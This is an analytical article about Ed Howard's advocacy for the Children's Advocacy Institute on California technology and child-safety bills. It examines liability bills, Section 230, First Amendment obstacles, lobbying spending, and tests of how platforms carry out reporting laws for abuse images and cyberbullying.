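# Ed Howard's advocacy on technology and children in Sacramento

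## Howard's role in Sacramento and the law behind the bills

Ed Howard is a California lawyer and lobbyist who serves as senior counsel and senior policy advocate for the Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI), a research and advocacy centre at the University of San Diego School of Law. He works from Sacramento on bills meant to make technology companies prevent harm to children or pay for it. The early bills concerned social media, and since 2025 several have concerned artificial intelligence. Nearly all of them face legal obstacles from Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of what others post, and from the First Amendment's protection of speech.

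### The post and the institute

Robert Fellmeth, a law professor who had been one of consumer advocate Ralph Nader's young investigators, founded the Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) in 1989. According to its *Program Overview* (2026), CAI has offices in San Diego, Sacramento and Washington, D.C., and Jessica Heldman has directed it since Fellmeth retired in 2025. It still works mainly on foster care and the courts that handle child abuse cases. It trains law students, sues state agencies and files briefs in other people's cases, and it raises its whole advocacy budget from grants, donations, attorney fees, and settlement money that courts pass on to charities. On its website, CAI lists eight full-time staff and claims to have drafted and won more "first-in-the-nation" laws on online risks to children than any other organisation, though that count is its own and depends a good deal on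 how narrowly each law is described.

Howard joined CAI in 2007, after some years as a policy consultant in the state Senate. He had also lobbied before that. *Your Request for Advice* (2000), a letter from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's ethics regulator, mentions that he was registered as in-house lobbyist for the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, a consumer group he left in 1999 for private practice.

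Much of Howard's current job is sponsoring bills. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes it and organises support, while the legislator who carries it is its author. CAI drafts text, recruits other groups as co-sponsors, and then writes to each committee that will hear the bill. Howard tailors these letters to their readers. In July 2025 he wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost, about AB 316, a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own. The letter, the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), opens by arguing that the bill would head off motions and appeals, and so would more likely save the courts money than cost them any. Howard gave no figures for the savings or the costs. Two months later, the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for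 Signature* (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, with a shorter version of the cost argument and several pages of recent headlines about chatbots.

He also talks to reporters, and CAI publicises the coverage. In *CAI's Ed Howard Quoted in CalMatters on California's Child Online Privacy Laws*, Gonzalez reports that Howard was asked why the United States has no single privacy law for children like Brazil's. He said the biggest reason "by a wide margin" is "the power of money in our system". The CalMatters article put technology companies' political spending and lobbying in California at more than $39 million in 2025. Yet Howard can sound hopeful about legislators. In *CAI's Ed Howard, Senior Policy Advocate, Quoted on Social Media Protections*, Gonzalez reports him saying that he has never seen "bipartisan fury" like that now directed at the companies.

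The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) has published an annual record of state legislators' votes since 1997, and Heldman and Howard co-signed the opening letter of the 2025 edition. That year's *Children's Legislative Report Card* covers forty bills, on subjects from foster care to immigration. Earlier editions gave each legislator a percentage, but this one prints only the votes. CAI itself co-sponsored several of the forty bills, and the card records a vote against them as a vote against children, which makes it as much a lobbying tool as a record.

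In the same document, CAI explains why it puts so much work into technology bills. The first aim is to pass laws. The second, which CAI calls "fundamentally more critical", is to teach the public, including judges, about content delivery algorithms, the software that chooses which posts a platform shows each user. CAI reasons that judges who understand the software will be less likely to dismiss injury suits based only on a company's description of its own product. It expects more suits to then reach discovery, the stage at which companies must hand over internal documents, and those documents to strengthen the case for reform. CAI denies that this amounts to biasing judges, and it sees "consistent dividends" in recent rulings. But plaintiffs' lawyers were making the same arguments directly to the same judges, and CAI offers no way to separate its influence from theirs.

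### For whom Howard testifies

Digital Democracy, a database of legislative hearings run by the news organisation CalMatters, lists Howard under two names, with 23 testimonies on its *Edward Howard* page and 11 on its *Ed Howard* page. His testimony in 2025 and 2026 went well beyond platforms, covering relatives of foster children, nitrous oxide sold online, age checks for skin-care products, consumer finance, the state's antitrust statute, and the transcription of depositions.

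Howard did not always speak for CAI. CalMatters' *Howard Advocacy, Inc* page connects him with that lobbying firm, and the filings collected in California Target Book's *AB 711* show that the Deposition Reporters Association paid the firm $18,000 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The filings name AB 711, a bill on hiring court reporters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 711 (Chen)* lists the association as one of the bill's two sponsors, so Howard was almost certainly representing it when he testified on the bill in March 2025. He probably also represented it on AB 882, a bill on electronic court reporting that the association supported, according to CalMatters' *Deposition Reporters Association Of California* page. Between 2016 and 2018 he appeared three times for a related centre at the law school, as CalMatters' *Center for Public Interest Law* page records. For the antitrust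 and consumer-finance bills, his name on a witness list is not evidence that CAI took a position.

It is easier to establish whom Howard represented on the technology bills. CalMatters' *Children's Advocacy Institute at University of San Diego School of Law* page lists him as representing CAI on AB 316 in 2025, on the cyberbullying bill SB 1504 in 2024, and on AB 2511, a law on selling age-restricted products online, in 2018. CalMatters' *Children's Advocacy Institute* page shows that Kimberly Stone and Cathleen Galgiani testified for CAI on several technology bills in 2025, which is one more reason to distinguish Howard's statements from the institute's.

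### How a California bill moves

AB 711 is a useful example of the legislative process because it ran into almost no problems. "AB" marks a bill that began in the Assembly, the lower house, and "SB" marks one that began in the Senate. AB 711 requires a party filing a discovery motion to state whether the two sides have conferred about hiring a court reporter, so that they do not book two. Assemblymember Phillip Chen, its author, introduced it in February 2025.

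A new bill goes first to a policy committee, chosen by subject. Before the hearing, legislative staff publish an analysis describing what the bill would do, the arguments on each side and outside groups' registered positions. A group can support a bill, oppose it, or register as "oppose unless amended", meaning it will fight the bill unless the author makes specified changes. Much of the bargaining over technology bills happens through this last position. At the hearing, witnesses testify and the committee votes. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed AB 711 by 12 to 0 on 25 March, the day Howard testified.

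Bills that would cost the state money go next to the Appropriations Committee. AB 711 did not have to, but many of CAI's bills do. The committee places the costlier bills in its suspense file and later decides them in bulk, without fresh testimony and usually without giving reasons. SB 659, a 2025 bill aimed at Amazon's compliance with AB 2511, died there. CAI's report card likens the suspense file to the Star Chamber and blames "big tech". That accusation is hard to prove or rebut when the committee gives no reasons.

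The full house then votes on the bill, which is called the floor vote. The Assembly passed AB 711 by 70 to 0 in May, and the bill then went through the same steps in the Senate, from policy committee to Appropriations if needed to the floor. The Senate passed it unchanged by 35 to 0 on 3 July. If the Senate had changed the text, the Assembly would have had to vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He can also remove or reduce money in a bill, but he cannot otherwise edit it. Newsom signed AB 711 on 28 July. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so in decades, so a veto is final in practice. A veto ended SB 771, a 2025 bill on platforms' liability for civil rights violations.

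### Section 230

A bill that survives all of this can still fail in court, mainly because of Section 230. In June 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard HR 117, a resolution urging Congress to pass a bill under which Section 230 would expire after two years. The committee's analysis, *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026), contains a useful history of the statute. Committee staff wrote it for the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was also the resolution's author. Their commentary is critical of the statute, but their account of its text and the early cases is standard.

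Under defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, a newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement it prints. A bookshop or newsstand, which the law calls a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service that did not screen its users' posts, as a distributor. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial court reached the opposite result on different facts. A brokerage firm had sued the online service Prodigy over a user's post on its bulletin board. Because Prodigy advertised that it controlled what appeared there, the court concluded that it resembled a newspaper. Together, the two rulings gave online services a reason not to screen posts, since a service that tried to remove offensive ones took on liability for all those it missed.

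Congress responded in 1996 with an amendment by Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden. Under its first protection, which reverses *Stratton Oakmont*, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under the second, a service does not become liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Another clause bars any suit or liability under a state law that is inconsistent with these protections. This clause matters in Sacramento because it lets a federal judge set aside a California statute.

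Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and Congress has since added an exception for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. It also covers only information that someone else provided. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps make harmful material can lose its protection for it. Much of the later argument about algorithms depends on that definition.

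A year later, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) made the statute as broad as it is. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for merchandise celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran as the supposed seller. Zeran received death threats. He reported the posts to AOL repeatedly, then sued it for removing them too slowly. He conceded that Section 230 protected AOL from being treated as a *publisher*, but argued that AOL knew about the posts after his reports and that a distributor with knowledge is liable. The federal appeals court rejected this argument. It held that distributor liability is only a kind of publisher liability, and that deciding whether to withdraw a post is what publishers do. A service that knows about a harmful post and leaves it up therefore has the same immunity as one that never saw it. Other courts followed the ruling and extended it far beyond defamation.

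The *Zeran* court also gave a practical reason. If a complaint were enough to create liability, services would face "ceaseless choices of suppressing controversial speech or sustaining prohibitive liability", and many would delete whatever anyone complained about.

Howard's letters start from a different worry about incentives. He argues that companies take care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause, as the makers of "literally every other invention" do. In his view, social media companies have lacked that motive for decades because courts misread Section 230. The idea that liability encourages care is old in negligence law, and it makes good sense. But in the July 2025 letter, Howard supports it with analogies and a rhetorical question about how social media companies would have behaved, and he doesn't address the *Zeran* court's point that a company can take care by deleting lawful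 speech.

### The First Amendment

Even if Congress repealed Section 230, the Constitution would still be an obstacle to some of these bills. Industry groups raise the Section 230 and constitutional objections separately. When AB 1394, a bill on child sexual abuse material and trafficking, reached Newsom in 2023, the technology trade group TechNet (2023) argued that late amendments had made federal law more likely to override the bill. In *Request for Veto*, Szabo (2023), general counsel of the trade group NetChoice, argued that it violated the First Amendment by imposing liability without fault.

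NetChoice was also a party to the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice brought facial challenges, asking courts to strike down the laws as a whole before anyone enforced them. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds like Facebook's and had not asked what else the laws covered. It said a facial challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. The majority also said that a platform that selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules is engaged in expression, much as a newspaper editor is, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. CAI's report card cites *Moody* as part of a trend against the platforms. That is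 a fair description of the ruling on facial challenges, which makes state laws harder to strike down as a whole, but the majority's reasoning about expression gives platforms a constitutional defence of their feeds that they can raise even where Section 230 does not apply.

The two defences are hard to reconcile, since a platform that calls its feed its own expression also denies liability on the ground that the content came from somebody else. Justice Clarence Thomas made this complaint in a 2024 dissent. A federal appeals court adopted similar reasoning that year in *Anderson v. TikTok*, holding that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child. *Moody* left undecided the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Howard's letters describe social media in nearly those terms,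 as software programmed to keep users looking at a screen by whatever means work. Platforms use such software but also enforce content rules, so a court would first have to decide which of the two a given law regulates.

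## Two defeated liability bills and the dispute over lobbying

Howard believes that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. CAI sponsored two bills based on that idea, and both failed. AB 2408, in 2022, would have made social media companies liable for addicting children. It died in a Senate committee without a public vote. SB 771, in 2025, would have penalised the companies when their algorithms helped someone violate civil rights law. Both houses passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

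### AB 2408 and the duty not to addict children

Assemblymembers Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, and Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, introduced AB 2408 with CAI's support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bill would let parents sue social media companies for addicting kids* (2022). The bill's two sponsors were CAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media. In the Paso Robles Daily News' *Social media liability bill introduced in state legislature*, Howard said "we shouldn't have to put in law" that such profitable corporations have "a duty not to make addicts of children".

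AB 2408 built on California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill would have treated a company's use of a feature that addicts a child as a lack of ordinary care. It included a private right of action, so injured people could sue for themselves rather than rely on public prosecutors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2408 (Cunningham)* (2022), a parent would have had to prove that the child became addicted and suffered harm, that the feature was a substantial factor in both, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill defined addiction as actual harm combined with either preoccupation with a platform or trouble cutting down despite wanting to. Each member of a successful class action would have received at least $1,000. Prosecutors could also have sued, for up to $25,000 per violation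 and another $250,000 if the violation was knowing and wilful.

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet responded that companies would shut adolescents out altogether, and that a single class action could cost nearly half a billion dollars. That figure is plausible, because at the minimum of $1,000 per child it would take 500,000 children, which is not many for a service popular with California's teenagers.

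In June 2022 Cunningham agreed to weaken the bill, and committee staff recorded his amendments as a response to the coalition. He removed the private right of action and the liability for past conduct, leaving enforcement to the attorney general and local prosecutors. He also made the bill's safe harbour much stronger, so that a company now had a defence if it audited its features every quarter and fixed any problems it found within 30 days. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2022) continued to promote the bill, though parents could no longer sue under it and a careful company could probably avoid paying anything.

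The legal theory was that the harm came from design, not posts. A recent precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their children died in a high-speed car crash. A Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed, and many users believed the app rewarded them for reaching 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 did not bar the suit because the parents were complaining about a product, not about anything Snap had published.

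The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the distinction between features and posts would not hold up in practice. A notification that Alice has left a comment exists only because she left one, so holding a company liable for sending it means holding it liable for her speech. The bill excluded liability for user content and for anything Section 230 protects, but judges would still have had to separate features from posts case by case.

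The Assembly had passed AB 2408 with 51 votes, as Senator Henry Stern and Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, noted in CalMatters' *California can end social media's immoral ploys to keep children clicking* (2022). Nobody had voted against the bill by 11 August, when the Senate Appropriations Committee left it on the suspense file without giving a reason. Cunningham blamed the committee's chair, Anthony Portantino, and a technology conference in Napa. Portantino's office did not answer a reporter's question, according to FOX 11's *Social media addiction bill fails in California Legislature*. Governing's *California Can No Longer Sue Social Media for Addicting Kids* reports that executives and lobbyists could pay $10,000 to $35,000 to attend the conference and talk to lawmakers, and that Portantino was among the guests. Meta's lobbying firm had already promised to "pursue every legislative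 avenue" against the bill.

### Howard's answer on the First Amendment

The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) tried again in 2023 with SB 287, by Senator Nancy Skinner. In a CAI press release about a similar law in Utah, Howard said California could again lead the country by enacting SB 287. He also defends the bill in LAist's *Lawmakers Want More Social Media Regulation*, where he gives his fullest reply to the constitutional objection. He argues that the algorithms that rank posts have no First Amendment rights of their own, and that "there is no blanket immunity to harm people through your speech".

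Howard's first point, that software has no rights, does not answer the opposing argument. Sophie Cope of EFF argued in the same article that the *company* has rights, as an editor does, and a year later the Supreme Court accepted much of that reasoning in *Moody*. Howard's argument has a better chance against feeds driven purely by users' behaviour, whose legal status *Moody* left undecided.

His second point is correct, but it only covers speech that the law can punish, and SB 287 went further. It kept AB 2408's rule on addiction and added liability for features that lead children to eating disorders or self-harm, and for showing them material on suicide methods or buying drugs. Cope observed that nobody objects to the same features when they show knitting videos. A diet tip that harms a 14-year-old is usually lawful to publish. By adding these harms, the sponsors addressed more of parents'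 worries but gave up much of the argument that the bill was only about design.

### SB 771 and threats that an algorithm delivers

SB 771 dealt with content directly. Stern, who had campaigned for AB 2408, wrote it, and the Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) co-sponsored it with consumer, Jewish and LGBTQ+ groups. Howard explained what prompted the bill in June 2025, in CAI's *Support and Co-Sponsorship for SB 771 (Stern)* (2025). That January, Meta had loosened its rules on hateful posts, and leaked internal guidance listed insults to immigrants, gay people and others that the company would now allow.

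The bill covered social media platforms with more than $100 million a year in revenue. A platform would owe an extra penalty if it violated certain existing civil rights laws or aided and abetted a user who did, including through its content delivery algorithm. The bill created no new kind of civil rights violation. It relied mainly on the Ralph Act, which prohibits violence and threats of violence against people because of race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits, and on the Bane Act, which prohibits threats or coercion that interfere with someone's legal rights. It also relied on a third statute, which covers sexual harassment in business and professional relationships.

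Two other clauses were meant to make such cases easier to prove. One would have let a court treat the use of an algorithm as the platform's own act, independent of the message the algorithm carried. The other would have presumed that a platform knows how its algorithms work and why they show a post to some users and not others.

The penalties depended on the company's state of mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 771 (Stern)* (2025) gives the original amounts, which the Senate Appropriations Committee then cut.

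| State of mind | Maximum penalty in March 2025 | Maximum after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Three months' gross revenue | $1 million |
| Knowing or wilful | Two months' gross revenue | $1 million |
| Reckless | One month's gross revenue | $500,000 |

In both versions a court could double the amount if the platform knew, or should have known, that the victim was a minor.

Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, so the highest penalty it could face fell from roughly $41 billion to what it takes in every three minutes. Howard complained about the cut in a revised letter that the Children's Advocacy Institute sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July, arguing that penalties must exceed the profit from breaking the law. By that standard, the amended bill would have worked only if there were many violations, because each carried its own penalty. To show Meta's size,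 he listed its "annual gross revenue" as $134.34 billion and General Motors' as $23.40 billion, but those figures are gross profits. GM's revenue that year was about $187 billion, more than Meta's, so his comparison is wrong as stated, although Meta's much higher profits support his point about deterrence.

### A post the bill covered and one it did not

In the letters, Howard gives the example of a flyer saying that LGBTQ+ residents will be murdered if they leave home to vote. The writer gives copies to a friend, who finds out where those residents live and delivers the flyers to their homes. Howard argues that the friend could be liable as well as the writer. In the online version, the writer uploads the flyer, and a platform uses its data on users to deliver it to the people it threatens.

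Speech alone violates the Bane Act only if it threatens violence against a particular person or group, the targets reasonably fear that violence, and the speaker appears able to carry it out. A credible version of the flyer meets all three conditions and interferes with the right to vote, so its writer has broken the law. The platform's liability depends on whether it aided the writer.

A post that says "gay people are sinners", one of the statements in Meta's leaked guidance, threatens nobody, so a platform would not be aiding a violation however many people its algorithm showed the post to. Howard drew the same line when he told Katzenberger, a reporter for POLITICO, that even "the most salacious, the rudest, the most inflammatory speech" stays protected until it becomes the kind of threat that would stop someone from speaking. On that reading, SB 771 would not have applied to most of the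 posts that Howard quoted as the reason for it.

The flyer example also has a gap. The friend has presumably read the flyer, while a platform delivers billions of posts that no employee has seen. California law normally requires someone who aids and abets to know about the wrongdoer's purpose and intend to help. This requirement is the basis of the main objection in *California wants to make platforms pay for offensive user posts*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. Hardly anyone believes that platforms design their algorithms to assist civil rights violations, so under the normal standard the bill would never apply. FIRE argues that it could only have an effect by creating liability for *reckless* aiding, where a company knows of a serious risk and ignores it. With the presumption that platforms understand their algorithms, a plaintiff would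 only need to say that the company knew harmful posts might get through and kept the algorithm running.

FIRE also relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found that platforms had not aided terrorism when their algorithms treated posts by the Islamic State like any others. The bill's supporters never really answered this objection. They could have pointed out that the Supreme Court allows a state to convict someone for making a threat recklessly, but a person who makes a threat at least knows what it says. In its veto request to Newsom, FIRE (2025) predicted that courts would quickly block the law.

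Some of the other criticism was careless. Lilly (2025) of NetChoice suggested in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* that a news report about a hate crime might incur a penalty because it could inspire a reader to commit another, but none of the statutes works that way. The more serious worry was over-removal, as in *Zeran*. A company that faces a $500,000 penalty for each threat it recklessly delivers has good reason to delete angry political speech too.

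### Section 230 in theory and in court

In the July letter, Howard argues for a narrower reading of Section 230, mostly by quoting the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff. They argued that the statute does not protect a platform that materially contributes to unlawful conduct or intentionally amplifies it. FIRE replies that "by itself, the algorithm does not cause any harm recognized by law", and that the harm comes from the post, which belongs to someone other than the platform. FIRE also says that even a chronological feed needs an algorithm, so treating the algorithm as a separate act would leave nothing of Section 230.

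On SB 771, FIRE has the better argument, because delivering Howard's flyer would hurt nobody if it contained no threat. The argument is much weaker against AB 2408, because constant notifications can keep a child awake whatever the messages contain. Howard called both of SB 771's clauses on algorithms "indisputably true" and cited the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the first. But the committee's staff had written only that *Moody* might have opened a "narrow" space for liability, and that the clause would remain subject to Section 230. Elsewhere, supporters more candidly acknowledged "formidable obstacles" but still thought the bill worth trying, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 771 (Stern)* (2025).

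Federal appeals courts were already divided in 2025. The court in *Anderson* had ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed a suit claiming that Facebook and Google had radicalised the gunman in the Charleston church shooting. One Fourth Circuit judge would have let part of the suit proceed, reasoning that Facebook makes its own statement when it suggests that a user join a hate group. The Ninth Circuit had not decided the question by mid-2025, and a federal trial court in California had rejected the *Anderson* approach.

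Plaintiffs have since done better, mostly without new statutes. Meta lost cases in March 2026, and speakers at a Sacramento event covered by the Daily Journal expected the losses to weaken the industry's position with legislators. According to Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, the jury trials took place in California and New Mexico. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, reports that both Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were found negligent. It also says that Meta then tried to have immunity from child safety claims written into a federal bill. If so, Meta was not confident that Section 230 already gave it that immunity.

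In late August Meta agreed to a settlement that Common Sense Media (2026) called a "landmark". A settlement binds the parties and sets no precedent, so this one left the meaning of Section 230 unchanged. The backers of AB 2408 had warned in 2022 that a company could offer "staggering sums in settlement" to keep an appeals court from ever ruling, and that a published decision might take a decade. They were too pessimistic about juries, which reached verdicts within four years of the bill's defeat.

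Neither Howard nor CAI seems to have taken a public position on HR 117, the 2026 resolution asking Congress to let Section 230 expire. Their support can't be assumed, because Howard argues that judges have misread the statute, and judges could correct that misreading without repeal.

### The veto and the explanation from money

LegiScan's *CA SB771* records that the Senate passed the bill 29 to 4 in June 2025, the Assembly passed it 51 to 2 in September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 8. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. The Assembly margin overstates the bill's support because 27 members did not vote, a common way in Sacramento to avoid supporting a bill without openly opposing it. The 51 votes were three short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

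Newsom called the bill "premature". In the message that The Washington Times (2025) quotes, he wrote that the state should first find out whether existing civil rights laws can deal with violations committed through algorithms, and strengthen them if they can't. The Market Institute, a free-market group, quotes him as sharing the aim of applying those laws equally "both online and offline". His reasoning took advantage of the sponsors' insistence that SB 771 left the substance of the law alone, which raised the question of why California needed the bill before anyone had tested that law. Howard had answered in June that victims should not have to wait through ten years of litigation.

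CAI's director, Jessica Heldman, gave its public reaction, saying she was "deeply disappointed" and hoped Newsom would propose bills of his own. Howard gave his better-known explanation, that money is the biggest obstacle, in July 2026 to Lecher and Bruno for their article *Brazil gives parents social media controls for their kids. Should the US?* (2026). He was discussing privacy law, not either bill. In a summary of the article, CalMatters quotes him as adding that "our system is uniquely vulnerable to the power of that money".

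The $39 million that technology companies spent in California in 2025 is a poor measure of the pressure on SB 771. CalMatters (2026) found that Meta spent nearly $30 million of it, including $20 million on its own political committee, which backs candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials, its highest total since it began in 2010, and Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying, according to Route Fifty (2026). The two companies' lobbying made up about a fifth of the $39 million and covered dozens of bills. California's lobbying filings list the bills a company worked on but not the amount spent on each. Campaign money may still frighten legislators who never receive any, but the filings can't show whether it does.

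Howard's explanation fits AB 2408 best, though it is incomplete even there. Industry pressure demonstrably removed the parents' right to sue, and the rest of the bill then died on the suspense file. But the First Amendment Coalition, a nonprofit that defends free speech, also opposed the bill, and its legal director, David Loy, told Communications Daily (2022) that it clearly violated platforms' editorial discretion. The bill had influential supporters too. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act* lists among them the state's attorney general and Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, whose members stood to gain from the original version.

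The same industry failed to stop SB 771 in either house, though the cut in penalties was a large concession. This bill also faced much broader opposition. *Victory* (2025), a statement from the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee (ADC), describes a coalition of more than 60 groups that feared platforms would delete criticism of Israel to avoid being sued. ADC says it worked with TechNet and another industry group, so the two campaigns partly overlapped, but ADC had its own reasons to object. It went too far in calling the bill a device for enforcing a particular definition of antisemitism, since liability depended on threats, coercion or harassment. The California chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) argued more carefully that the bill lacked explicit protection for political speech. CAIR also says Newsom's veto message acknowledged the danger that platforms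 might remove too much speech, although the reason he gave for the veto was timing.

Howard's remark about "bipartisan fury" also needs qualifying. Gonzalez reports that he made it after the 2025 session, while discussing platforms' failure to follow the laws on reporting abuse images and cyberbullying. In July he had told the Appropriations Committee that SB 771 had bipartisan support, but in October a spokesman for Assembly Republicans said that no Republican legislator had voted for it. Bipartisan support has been clearer for bills on addictive design. AB 2408 had a Republican author and the backing of Orange County's Republican chairman. On 31 August 2026, after a year of record spending by the industry, the state Senate voted 39 to 0 for AB 1709, which would bar platforms from offering addictive features to anyone under 16.

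## Laws on reporting abuse images and cyberbullying

CAI had more success when it asked platforms for less. Two laws it sponsored, AB 1394 in 2023 and SB 1504 in 2024, require platforms to accept and respond to reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and cyberbullying. Both began to apply on 1 January 2025. Within months, CAI complained in Sacramento that the largest companies had hidden the reporting tools, and in 2026 it won a much stricter version of AB 1394.

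### AB 1394 and abuse images

Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Heath Flora wrote AB 1394, and CAI and Common Sense Media sponsored it. Under the original rules, which FindLaw reproduces, California residents can report an image on a platform if they are identifiable in it as a minor and reasonably believe it is CSAM. A parent or stranger who finds the image has no right to report it this way. The platform must provide a reporting mechanism that is "reasonably accessible to users", a phrase the law does not define.

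After a report, the platform has 36 hours to confirm receipt in writing, through a channel that the user chooses and the company does not control. It must then update the user every seven days until it reaches a decision. The decision is due within 30 days, or 60 if something outside the platform's control delays it. If the platform has a reasonable basis to believe the image is CSAM, it must permanently block the image and make reasonable efforts to block copies.

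A platform that breaks these rules owes the user any actual losses plus up to $250,000 per violation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026), the $250,000 cap falls to $125,000 if the platform blocks the image before the user sues. It falls to $75,000 for most violations if the platform meets several conditions, including joining Take It Down, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Take It Down distributes hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known image without anyone looking at it.

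The second part of AB 1394 forbids a platform from knowingly facilitating the commercial sexual exploitation of a minor, which includes deploying a feature that is a substantial factor in making a child a victim. Damages run from $1 million to $4 million for each act. A platform is not liable under this part if it audits its features at least twice a year, acts on the risks within 30 days and gives its board the audit within 90 days. These steps do not protect it from damages under the reporting rules if it ignores a child's report.

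Howard signed the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 1394 (Wicks and Flora)* (2023), a letter about an earlier, tougher version of the bill. That version also covered reckless and negligent facilitation, set damages as high as $5 million, and required quarterly audits with an outside expert. Howard relied heavily on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Instagram's recommendations connected paedophiles with sellers of abuse images and that a warning screen let users "see results anyway". Howard argued that this screen proved Meta could find such images and chose to leave them up. But the screen appeared in response to searches, so it is better evidence that Meta recognised the search terms than that it had identified particular images. He had more direct evidence about reporting from a 2020 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection,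 in which a survivor described spending hours every day searching for and reporting images.

### SB 1504 and cyberbullying

California's Cyberbullying Protection Act, passed in 2022, applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It covered only bullying between pupils and did not require platforms to answer complaints. SB 1504, by Senator Henry Stern, extended the act to the bullying of any minor by anyone. The conduct must be severe or pervasive enough to put a reasonable child in fear, substantially harm the child's health, or interfere with school. The platform must provide a "prominent" reporting mechanism, confirm receipt of a report within 36 hours and later tell the person who made it what the platform decided.

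The bill's penalties shrank before it reached Newsom. In June 2024, it allowed up to $75,000 for each intentional violation and let teachers sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1504 (Stern)* (2024). In September, Howard, on behalf of the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked Newsom to sign the bill and described its final terms. The maximum was $10,000, only slightly above the $7,500 in the 2022 act. The attorney general could sue, as could a parent or school administrator who had made a report, but teachers no longer could.

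Unlike AB 1394, SB 1504 does not require platforms to remove anything, and Howard called its requirements basic customer service. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branch still worried that the bill would restrict speech. The group pointed out that the bill's examples of severe bullying could include a child threatening to punch a friend over stolen French fries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation added that the deadline for a decision, which was ten days at the time, would push platforms to delete posts without examining them.

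Howard answered that the bill had no penalty for leaving a post up. That is a good reply, because a platform can comply just as easily by telling the complainant that the post is not bullying. He also said that the examples came almost word for word from Meta's rules. His constitutional argument was weaker. He cited *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), in which the Supreme Court let householders stop advertisers from sending them mail they found offensive. But a platform that removes a post removes it for every reader, not only for the person who complained.

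### What CAI's testers found

In August 2025 the Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) published *Child Cruelty by Design*, a test of how Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok had carried out the two laws. Testers using the mobile apps started from a post and tried to report it, recording every screen. They stopped before the last click to avoid filing false reports. The table gives the number of clicks on each route, including that last click.

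| Platform | Abuse images | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 5 | 7 |
| Facebook | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| Snapchat | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| TikTok | 5 or 6 | 6 |

CAI's summary gives the range as "5 to 7 clicks or more", which is slightly too high at both ends.

To report abuse images on Instagram and Facebook, testers opened a three-dot menu, chose to report the post, and found a California option at the bottom of the next screen. On Instagram, this option was in noticeably smaller type than everything else. Both apps invited users to report if "your nudes have been shared", then showed an explanatory screen followed by a form. The form instructed users to paste in the post's web address, even though it was already filled in. CAI rightly objected to "nudes", because much abuse material involves no nudity. It also objected to "your", which might suggest that the child took the picture. Meta is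 less to blame for that word, since AB 1394 limited reporting to people shown in the images.

Snapchat had no California option. To find the reporting menu, users had to press and hold a post or find three small dots. They then chose among eleven reasons, none of which clearly referred to CSAM, and had 250 characters to describe what had happened.

TikTok had a dedicated form for reporting abuse images, with updates by text or email. But testers found it on only one of the three routes they tried, where they had to press bold words in a grey box that did not look like a link. The most natural choice, a category for the sexual exploitation of young people, offered a link for reporting cyberbullying instead.

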